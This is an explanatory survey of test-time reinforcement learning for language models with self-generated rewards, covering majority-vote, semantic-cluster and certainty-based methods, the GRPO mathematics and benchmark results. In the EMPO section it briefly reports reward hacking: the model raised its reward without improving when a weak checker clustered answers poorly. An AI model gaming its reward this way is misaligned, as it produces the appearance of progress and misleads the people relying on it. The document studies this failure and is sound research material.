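# Test-time adaptation of language models with self-generated rewards under distribution shift

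## Background: updating a language model on the questions it is being asked

Test-time adaptation means changing a model's weights during use, on the unlabelled inputs it has to answer. It is meant to address distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For language models the usual method is reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that sample outputs, score them, and make the high-scoring outputs more probable. In ordinary training the score comes from an answer key, a program or a human judge. These are often unavailable during use, so researchers use a self-generated reward, a score that depends only on the model's own outputs or probabilities. The most common version rewards an answer for matching the majority of the model's other attempts, and another rewards the model for being certain. Most of the experiments date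 from 2025 and 2026, and most use open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems with short final answers.

Suppose a school has a 7-billion-parameter model on its server and receives 30 competition problems, each with a whole-number answer that nobody at the school knows. The staff can have the model answer immediately, or they can first update it on the problems. To update it, they run 64 attempts at each problem, score every attempt by a rule that doesn't need the correct answers, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They repeat this dozens of times before collecting the 30 final answers, so those answers come from a slightly different model from the one that received the problems. Whether they are better depends on how often the scoring rule favours correct attempts.

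### The model as a policy

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the response and $\theta$ is the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In this setting, the action is the complete response.

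To produce a response, software draws one token at random from the distribution, appends it, and repeats. The finished text is a sampled answer, which papers call a rollout. Two sampled answers to the same question usually differ in wording and often in the final number. The temperature setting controls how much they vary. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 favors the most likely tokens, and a temperature near zero almost always picks the most likely one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, sampled its training answers at temperature 0.6 for most models and at 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and models with long reasoning.

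Because answers vary from draw to draw, a single attempt per question is a noisy measure of a model. The standard measure, pass@1, is the average chance that one sampled answer is correct. Evaluators draw $k$ answers to a question and compute

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer is correct and 0 if not, and then average over the questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes 64 answers per question on its competition benchmark; Zuo and colleagues take 16. Some papers write the same quantity as avg@16 or avg@32.

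The other measure, maj@n, grades only the most common of $n$ sampled answers. It can differ widely from pass@1. Suppose 25 of 64 attempts at a problem give the correct number and the other 39 are spread over a dozen wrong numbers, none of which appears more than six times. Then pass@1 is 0.39 and maj@64 is 1. If 30 of the 39 wrong attempts give the same number instead, pass@1 stays at 0.39 and maj@64 drops to 0.

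### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected score of a sampled answer. The policy-gradient update does so by moving the weights a small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the answer $y$ more probable, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The advantage $A(y)$ sets the sign and strength of the update, so a positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Because the update uses $A(y)$ as a constant and doesn't differentiate through the rule that produced it, any rule that outputs a number can supply the score, including a count of how many other attempts reached the same final number.

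Most studies of test-time adaptation get the advantage from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict what score a response should get, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops it. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and measures each against the group:

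$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If rewards are either 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the group receives a 1, each rewarded answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With two rewarded answers in a group of eight, the advantages are +1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. With six rewarded answers, they are +0.58 for those six and −1.73 for the other two. When all eight receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the question contributes nothing to that step.

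The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where the rewards hardly vary. This only affects how questions are weighted when an answer key determines the rewards, but it is more serious when attempts are rewarded for agreement. If 63 of 64 attempts then give the same number, the remaining attempt receives an advantage of about −7.9, whether its number is right or wrong.

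Two brakes limit the movement. GRPO compares an answer's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that drew it, and clips the credit once the ratio leaves a band around 1. That holds back single steps. The KL penalty works over the whole run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence between the current model and a reference model, at first the starting model. For each token it estimates the divergence as

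$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. A token whose probability has doubled since the start costs 0.19; one whose probability has halved costs 0.31.

How much this penalty restrains a model depends on $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, as did *TTRSD* (2026), a study that adapts models for images and text on 20 unlabelled examples. At 0.001 the restraint is weak: a token whose probability has doubled relative to the reference model receives a penalty of about 0.0002, while advantages are around 1. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep measuring change from the original model.

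*DeepSeekMath* expresses supervised fine-tuning, Proximal Policy Optimization, GRPO and several related methods as one gradient with three interchangeable parts: the source of the data, the source of the reward, and the algorithm that converts the reward into a weight update. Test-time adaptation with a self-generated reward uses the test questions as data and derives the reward from the model's own outputs. The algorithm runs as it would if the reward came from an answer key.

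### From rotated photographs to reinforcement learning

Training on unlabelled test data is older than language models. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) traces it to computer-vision work that used the easy faces in a photograph to help detect the difficult ones.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, turned this into a general method. They trained an image network both to name the object in an image and to identify which multiple of 90 degrees a program had rotated it by. The rotation task needs no human labels because the program records the angle. At test time, the network takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, using copies of the single test image, and then names the object. On video frames from seven classes, average accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 42.4% for the same jointly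 trained network with its weights frozen. Accuracy on ships rose from 66.7% to 77.8%, but accuracy on airplanes did not change, which the researchers attributed to rotation being a less meaningful task for airplanes. Consistent with this, they proved that for a convex model the extra steps help when, roughly, the gradient of the substitute task correlates with the gradient of the real one. Every self-generated reward raises the same question of whether its gradient correlates with that of the real task.

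The rotation method needs preparation, since somebody has to train the network on rotations before deployment. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed that requirement. Their method takes an image classifier as it stands and adjusts it to lower the entropy of its predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Entropy is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the method trains the classifier to be sure of itself. It changes only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, under 1% of the parameters. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, the error fell to 44.0%, against 49.9% for a baseline that only re-estimated the normalisation statistics.

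Two details in *Tent* are relevant to problems that later arose with language models. First, minimising entropy on a single prediction has a trivial solution, putting all probability on the most likely class. *Tent* avoids this by sharing the adjusted parameters across a batch of images. Second, the results depended heavily on the size of the shift. When a classifier trained on photographed house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, one pass of adaptation cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, adaptation made the classifier more certain but raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

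Agreement among a language model's answers provides another signal. If the model attempts a mathematics problem 64 times, a program can count how often each final number appears. The count has no useful gradient, but a policy-gradient update needs only a numerical reward for each answer. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues applied this to unlabelled test questions. They sampled many answers to each question and took the most common one as the pseudo-label (the answer treated as correct because no true one is available). They then gave a reward of 1 to each attempt that matched it and 0 to the rest, and updated the model with GRPO.

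### What voting and answer keys do differently

Choosing a model's most common answer does not require training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 reasoned answers to each question and returned the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. A 20-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, because voting helps little when correct answers are rare. Voting also requires final answers that a program can match against one another. The agreement reward has the same requirement, which is one reason why much of the literature uses mathematics problems.

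Plain voting does not change the model's weights, so it must repeat the extra computation for every question. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, use this difference to distinguish test-time scaling, which uses more computation for an answer, from test-time learning, which changes some state that the system then reuses. Zuo's method does both, since it uses the extra samples as its training signal.

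Updating the model takes more sampled answers than voting alone. A vote of 64 on 30 problems takes 1,920 answers. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem over 80 episodes on a set of that size, for a total of 153,600 if an episode is one pass through the problems. The updated model may do better in a single attempt, and the operator can still take a vote over its answers.

Training with an answer key also changes the weights, but towards the gold label, the true answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model is the best-known example. Its developers rewarded a response only for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, and that accuracy with voting reached 86.7%. R1-Zero is far larger than the models in most adaptation experiments, and it learned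 from questions with known answers that were separate from the test questions.

A hybrid method applies reinforcement learning to the test questions with their gold labels. Nobody would deploy it, because it leaks the answers into the weights, but Zuo and colleagues ran it as a practical ceiling for what adaptation without labels could reach on the same questions.

### Whole test set, single question, or stream

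Methods that adapt at test time differ in which questions they use for an update and how long the update lasts. Niu and colleagues treat these choices as independent, so a method may learn from one input and keep the change permanently, or learn from a large batch and then discard the change. Three protocols cover most of the experiments.

The usual protocol for language models is to adapt to a whole test set and then answer it. *PaceReasoner* (2026) defines this formally as starting with a model and a set of test questions, updating the model with rewards derived from its own inference, and then scoring the updated model on the same questions. Zuo and colleagues do this separately for each benchmark. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise adapts on the full evaluation set, or on the official test split where one exists. The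 protocol suits the school with its 30 problems and no deadline, but it suits a public chatbot badly because the first person to ask would have to wait while the model trained on everyone else's questions. The resulting score covers only the questions the model trained on, so whether the improvement carries over to other questions has to be measured separately.

Under the single-question protocol, the model adapts to one input, answers it, and returns to its original weights, as in the standard version of Sun's rotation method. A bad update can spoil only one answer, but nothing useful carries over to later questions. An agreement reward looks weak here because it reaches its maximum when every attempt gives the same number, and that number is most likely the current majority answer, which a plain vote would have returned without any training. Much of the case for changing the weights therefore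 depends on training on some questions improving the answers to others.

In the setting closest to real deployment, inputs arrive in a stream and the model keeps updating without ever resetting. Sun and colleagues tested a streaming version with a single gradient step per image. On the corrupted photographs, its accuracy was still rising towards the end of 50,000 images, but each stream contained only one kind of corruption. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, survey the harder case in which the kind of input keeps changing without any signal. They warn of catastrophic forgetting, where the model loses abilities it originally had, and error accumulation, where training on wrong pseudo-labels makes the model produce worse ones, and the errors keep building because the model is never reset. Their evidence comes from image models. Zuo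 and colleagues left streaming data to future work.

### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions recur in the experiments. All of them have short answers that a program can check.

| Benchmark | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 per year | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| AMC | 83 or 40, depending on the version | Problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the round before AIME |
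| MATH-500 | 500 | A sample from the MATH collection of competition problems, in five levels of difficulty |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, with four options per question |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | Multiple-choice questions across 14 subjects, with up to ten options each |

Chance accuracy and test-set size affect how to read almost any result on these sets. A model that guesses at random scores 25% on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the smaller models in Zuo's experiments, starts at 24.9%. Guessing almost never works on AIME, but the set has only 30 problems, so one problem that flips from always wrong to always right raises pass@1 by 3.3 points. Drawing 16 or 64 answers per problem reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

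## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers

TTRL differs from reinforcement learning with an answer key only in the reward function. Zuo and colleagues give their version in a few lines of Python. Their code now runs inside verl, a reinforcement learning library, where one setting turns the method on.

### The loop

For each question, the software does the following:

1. Sample 64 responses from the current model.
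2. Extract the final answer from each response. In mathematics this is usually the contents of a box in which the prompt tells the model to put its answer.
3. Count the answers and take the most common one as the pseudo-label.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every response whose answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
5. Keep 32 of the 64 responses, compute their GRPO advantages and update the weights.
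6. Continue with the updated model, returning to the first question after the last.

In symbols, if $a_i$ is the answer extracted from the $i$-th of $N$ responses, the pseudo-label and the rewards are

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{y}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the agreement reward. Step 5 drops half of the responses to save computation: a larger vote gives a steadier pseudo-label, but the update doesn't need all 64.

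Zuo and colleagues used a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and lowered it along a cosine curve. They limited responses to 3,072 tokens, or 32,768 for models with long reasoning. They made 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through AMC and 80 through AIME 2024, because they expected small, difficult sets to need more exploration. Counting repeats, the model is therefore trained on 5,000 questions for MATH-500 and 2,400 for AIME.

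The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm seems to matter little. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, accuracy followed nearly the same curve when Zuo and colleagues replaced GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization or with PRIME, which also scores intermediate steps. Temperature and batch size matter more. Two AIME runs with unsuitable values failed, and in both the entropy of the model's outputs stayed high.

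### A worked example

Suppose a group has eight sampled answers: 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9 and 31. The pseudo-label is 12, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each response ending in 12 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update then makes the four responses ending in 12 more probable, including their reasoning, and makes the other four less probable.

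This calculation doesn't use the true answer. If the true answer is 7, the two correct attempts get −1, the same as the attempt that ended in 31. Every attempt that doesn't give the most common answer gets the same reward, even if it gives the second most common, which here is 7.

Now suppose that after some training all eight attempts give 12. Every reward is then 1 and every advantage is 0, so the reward produces no update on this question, whether 12 is right or wrong. If the run has a KL penalty, only that penalty still updates the model here, moving it back towards the reference model.

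The same thing happens with an answer key. The reinforcement learning system described in *DAPO* (2025) uses one, and it discards questions on which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong and samples others in their place. If the model never gets a question right, an answer key gives every attempt a reward of 0, so the question has no effect. But an agreement reward still favours whichever answer wins the vote, so the question moves the weights towards a wrong answer.

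In the extreme case, all eight answers in a group differ. Python's counter breaks ties in favour of whichever answer came first, so that response gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The first response then has an advantage of +2.65, the largest that a group of eight can produce with rewards of 0 and 1, and the other seven have −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards an arbitrary answer when its answers show no agreement.

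### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) proposed the same reward at about the same time in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and called their method Self-Rewarded Training. They mostly used it on separate training sets, such as 12,000 problems from MATH or the 17,398 competition problems of the DAPO dataset, and then tested the model on competitions it had not trained on. For test-time adaptation, they trained the model on the unlabelled test set itself.

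| | TTRL | Self-Rewarded Training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers per question | 64 for the vote, 32 of them for the update | 32 for both |
| Algorithm | GRPO | RLOO |
| Learning rate | peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷, then falling | 10⁻⁶, usually constant |
| Temperature | 0.6, or 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Math and long-reasoning models | 1.0 |
| Usual training questions | the test set | a separate unlabelled set |

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group:

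$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the worked example, the responses ending in 12 get +0.57 and the others get −0.57, which is close to what GRPO does. The difference grows as a group approaches agreement. If one answer out of 64 differs from the rest, it gets −1 under RLOO and −7.9 under GRPO. Questions on which the model's answers nearly all agree therefore have less influence under RLOO, which matters when the shared answer may be wrong.

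Shafayat and colleagues leave a response out of the vote if the program can't extract an answer from it, and they drop the question if no response in the group has a readable answer. Without a rule like this, "no answer" could win the vote, and the model would be rewarded for responses without a readable answer.

The vote adds little computation to training. Shafayat and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with an answer key typically samples 16 to 64 responses per question anyway, so their version needs no additional sampling.

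### Labels from the current model

Training on answers chosen by voting predates both methods. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 responses to each training question from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They kept the responses that reached the most common answer and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. On the GSM8K test set, accuracy with voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

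Huang and colleagues took the vote once, with the original model, so any wrong label stayed in place for all 10,000 training steps. Their method also learned only from the winning responses. TTRL makes the losing responses less probable as well, and it takes a new vote each time a question recurs. Over 80 passes through AIME, it votes 80 times on each problem, and the winning answer can change between votes.

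If the correct answer in the eight-answer example is 7 and the label is fixed at 12, correct attempts never earn a reward. If the software recomputes the label, they start to earn one as soon as 7 overtakes 12. Updates on this question make 12 more probable, so apart from luck in the sampling, the change has to come from training on other questions. For example, training on a similar problem might fix a mistake that led to 12, and 7 might then rise from two votes to five. The same process can also turn a right label into a wrong one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks such changes with a flip rate, the share of recent steps at which a problem's pseudo-label changed.

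Zuo and colleagues argue that recomputing the labels is one of the main reasons TTRL works. They say that methods like that of Huang and colleagues are limited by the original model's voting accuracy, and that TTRL passes this limit because a better model produces better labels. One problem with this argument is that a single round of fine-tuning took PaLM well past its original voting accuracy on GSM8K, so the limit isn't strict, at least when the model trains on one set of questions and is tested on another.

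The second problem comes from a direct comparison by Shafayat and colleagues, who computed pseudo-labels once with the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stored them, and ran reinforcement learning against them. Accuracy was comparable to the version with fresh labels, and training was more stable. Recomputing lets the labels improve in principle, but it brought no clear benefit in this experiment. Some of TTRL's advantage over the 2022 method may come from reinforcement learning itself.

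### What the vote needs

Like plain voting, TTRL needs final answers that a program can compare. If the program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, it splits the votes for a single answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks have no suitable criterion for a vote. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), for example, agreement among sampled programs doesn't reliably show that they are correct, so a majority vote is not a dependable reward for code generation.

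The question should also have only one right answer. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested TTRL on tasks with several valid solutions, such as reconstructing a three-dimensional structure from limited evidence. Given a fixed number of attempts at the structure task, Qwen3-8B found 9% of the valid solutions after TTRL and 55% after training with correctness labels. TTRL's accuracy was close to perfect in several of the structure experiments because the model kept giving the same valid solution. The agreement reward had scored every other valid solution as wrong.

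The more samples the vote includes, the more likely it is to pick the model's most probable answer. Suppose 60% of a model's samples give the right answer and 40% give one particular wrong answer. A vote among 5 samples picks the right answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it about 95% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, the vote among 65 picks the wrong answer about 95% of the time.

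Agreement among a model's answers varies widely across real questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports the agreement among 32 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to each of 83 AMC problems. On some problems nearly all the answers matched, while on others they were so divided that a second sample of 32 might have produced a different pseudo-label.

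More sampling can't help if the answer the model gives most often is wrong, so that answer has to be right often enough. Shafayat and colleagues express this condition as a positive generation-verification gap, which for voting means that the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt (maj@n is higher than pass@1). They expect the reward to be useful as long as this holds at each step of training. The condition concerns an average over questions, so the vote can meet it and still be wrong on many of them.

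On the GSM8K training questions, Huang and colleagues found that PaLM's most common answer was more likely to be correct when more responses agreed on it, but these were grade-school problems and PaLM is a very large model. The vote is a weaker guide on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, the gain fell from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest, which they attribute to the model's lack of prior knowledge.

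TTRL's effect also depends on the format of the question. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) applied TTRL to the same medical questions in two formats. Accuracy rose steadily when the model wrote free-form answers and collapsed when it chose among four options. Wrong free-form answers tend to differ from one another, but with only four options, many wrong answers are the same, and one of them can easily win the vote.

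### From matching strings to matching meanings

If three responses name the main gas in the atmosphere as "nitrogen", "N₂" and "nitrogen gas", an exact comparison counts three different answers. Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before counting them.

EMPO compares each response to a question in turn with one member of every existing cluster. The response joins a cluster if the two answers mean the same thing, and starts a new one if it matches none. In mathematics, a parser compares the answers. For other subjects, Zhang and colleagues use a separate 1.5-billion-parameter language model that its developers trained to check a student's answer against a correct one. EMPO replaces the correct answer with another response to the same question and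 uses this model to judge whether the two are equivalent.

The reward is the cluster's share of the group:

$$r_i = \frac{|C(o_i)|}{G}$$

where $C(o_i)$ is the cluster that contains response $o_i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. In the worked example, each 12 gets 0.5, each 7 gets 0.25, and 9 and 31 get 0.125. After normalisation the advantages are +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. The leading answer still becomes more probable, but the runner-up loses less than the answers that appeared once. He and colleagues describe this as a soft form of majority voting.

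Repeated updates of this kind concentrate the responses in fewer clusters. This lowers the semantic entropy $H$, which has the same form as the entropy that *Tent* minimises but uses each cluster's share of the responses instead of a class probability. EMPO trains only on questions whose $H$ lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold can exclude questions on which nearly every answer is different, where TTRL pushes the model hardest towards an arbitrary answer. The lower threshold excludes questions on which the model's answers already agree. EMPO has no KL penalty and relies partly on this filter to keep training stable.

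Zhang and colleagues trained on unlabelled questions separate from the test set. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while GRPO with gold labels reached 46.8%. For other subjects, they trained general Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 questions and tested them on MMLU-Pro. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 32.1% to 50.1%, while training with gold labels reached 54.5%.

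Much of the MMLU-Pro improvement probably came from following the answer format better. Five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the same 7-billion-parameter model to 46.8%. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 6.8% to 34.1% with EMPO and to 35.3% with the five examples alone. Since 6.8% is below what random guessing would score, the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable option letter.

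EMPO also depends on the model giving reasonably consistent answers from the start. Qwen2.5 base models did, but Llama 3 base models answered so inconsistently that training failed to converge, so Zhang and colleagues had to start from instruction-tuned Llama models.

### Where agreement on meaning breaks down

The quality of the clusters limits what EMPO can do. Zhang and colleagues first compared answers with DeBERTa, a language model with about 300 million parameters. It clustered them poorly, which led to frequent reward hacking, where the model being trained raised its reward without getting better at the task. The larger checker solved this, but it was itself trained with supervision. Zhang and colleagues argue that they use the checker only to decide whether two answers are the same, never which is better. That distinction is fair, but the reward no longer comes from the adapted model's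 outputs alone.

The answers in these experiments were also short. The comparison covers only the final boxed answer, not the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues removed questions whose reference answer had more than 128 characters and questions containing the word "prove" or "proof". The length filter needs reference answers, which an operator adapting a model to new questions wouldn't have. EMPO thus extends voting to short phrases and expressions, but its results provide little evidence about essays, proofs or advice.

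Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, scored responses by similarity instead of equivalence for translation and summarisation, where two good responses hardly ever match. A small embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the response's score is its average cosine similarity to the others. Unusual responses distorted these averages, especially with weaker models, so Jiang and colleagues discarded everything outside the largest cluster before scoring. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

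For translation from French, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.6 to 20.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved only from 24.3 to 24.7. The reward favours the most typical response, which is sensible when the typical response is good and the main problem is an occasional bad one.

When a model gives longer advice, most of its responses can share a serious fault. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of two medical responses that recommend the same action but differ in their warnings about when it is unsafe. A vote on the recommendation counts them as equal. If most responses leave out a warning, a vote on the full content can reward the omission and penalise a response that includes it.

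## Rewarding the model's own certainty

A certainty reward scores a response using the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token while writing it. The score is higher when those probabilities are more concentrated. Unlike voting, this doesn't require a program to compare answers. Four methods from May and June 2025 use different formulas for this reward. Seemingly minor differences between the formulas, such as whether they add or average over tokens, largely determine how training goes wrong.

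### Certainty about one token

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four tokens. The table gives four possible sets of next-token probabilities and three measures of certainty for each, using natural logarithms.

| Case | Probabilities | Entropy | Log-probability of the top token | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Leaning | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | −0.36 | 0.43 |
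| Confident | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 2.08 |
| Torn between two | 0.500, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | −0.69 | 2.42 |

Entropy is the quantity that *Tent* minimises, applied here to tokens instead of image classes. Log-probability depends on which token the sampler draws: in the "leaning" case it is −0.36 for the top token and −2.30 for any of the others, while the entropy is 0.94 either way. Self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ and the model's distribution $p$ over a vocabulary $V$:

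$$\text{KL}(U \parallel p) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} \log\left(|V|\, p_j\right)$$

Entropy and self-certainty rank the last row differently. The model there splits most of its probability between two tokens, so its entropy is four times that of the confident model, but its self-certainty is higher. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly measures how little probability the model assigns to the unlikely ones. With Qwen2.5's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the probability of the top token has almost no direct effect on the score.

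### Certainty about a whole response

RENT, which Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced, averages the entropy over the $T$ tokens of a response and reverses the sign:

$$r_{\text{RENT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

EM-RL comes from Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. It has two versions, and both add over tokens instead of averaging. One uses the log-probability of the response and the other uses the token entropies:

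$$r_{\text{sequence}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad r_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence (RLSC) uses the raw probability of the response as the reward, $r_{\text{RLSC}} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.36 under RLSC and −1.02 under the sequence version of EM-RL.

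*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) derives RLSC from majority voting. It trains the model to increase the probability that two independent responses are identical, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$. Two solutions count as identical only if they match word for word. In a majority vote, differently worded solutions agree if they end in the same number, so the two objectives can favour different responses.

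Intuitor, the method in Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, averages self-certainty over the response:

$$r_{\text{Intuitor}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \parallel p_t)$$

*Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two EM-RL rewards, one based on log-probability and the other on token entropy, have the same expected value, which is the negative entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. It also shows that they lead to different updates. Changing the weights changes both which responses the model produces and the score of any given response, but a policy-gradient update accounts only for the first effect. With log-probability, the second effect averages to zero, so leaving it out doesn't change the expected gradient. With token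 entropy it doesn't average to zero, so the token version of EM-RL follows only part of the true gradient.

Omitting this part of the gradient may not hurt in practice. Zhao and colleagues changed the weights to raise self-certainty directly, without treating it as a fixed reward. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while the policy-gradient version stayed stable. Huang, Yu and colleagues got consistent improvements from the full gradient, but they were adapting Whisper, a speech recognition model, to noise and accents.

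### Why certainty might indicate correctness

All four methods assume that confident outputs are more often correct. Agarwal and colleagues add the condition that the model must already be reasonably capable at the task.

He and colleagues trace this assumption to work on classifiers, including a 2004 method by Grandvalet and Bengio that minimised entropy on unlabelled examples. Examples of the same class tend to form clusters. If the boundary between two classes cuts through a cluster, many examples lie close to the boundary and the classifier's predictions for them are uncertain. Lowering the entropy of the predictions moves the boundary towards a gap between clusters, where the real division is more likely to be.

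The argument only partly applies to language models. A model may be unsure whether to write "so" or "therefore", which doesn't affect whether the solution is right. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that certainty near the end of a response predicted accuracy much better than certainty near the beginning. Certainty about the tokens of the final answer itself was a poor predictor, probably because the model is mostly copying a number that its reasoning has already produced, right or wrong. RENT still averages certainty over the whole response.

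The assumption also fails on some tasks and models. Agarwal and colleagues tested EM-RL on predicting whether a person would agree with a statement, given other statements about that person's values. Accuracy rose only from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 40.6% to 41.0% with token entropy as the reward, compared with 52.0% after training with gold labels. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning habits that Qwen models start with, which would make its certainty less reliable.

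### What each method achieved

Only RENT and part of the RLSC experiment are strictly test-time adaptation. EM-RL and Intuitor trained on questions separate from the test set, so their results are evidence about the reward, not about adapting to a particular test set.

| Method | Sampled answers per question | Training questions | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | 5 | the test questions, except for GSM8K | six instruction-tuned models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
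| EM-RL | 4 | 35,000 mathematics and 25,000 coding questions | one 7-billion-parameter model for each subject |
| RLSC | 16 | AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters |
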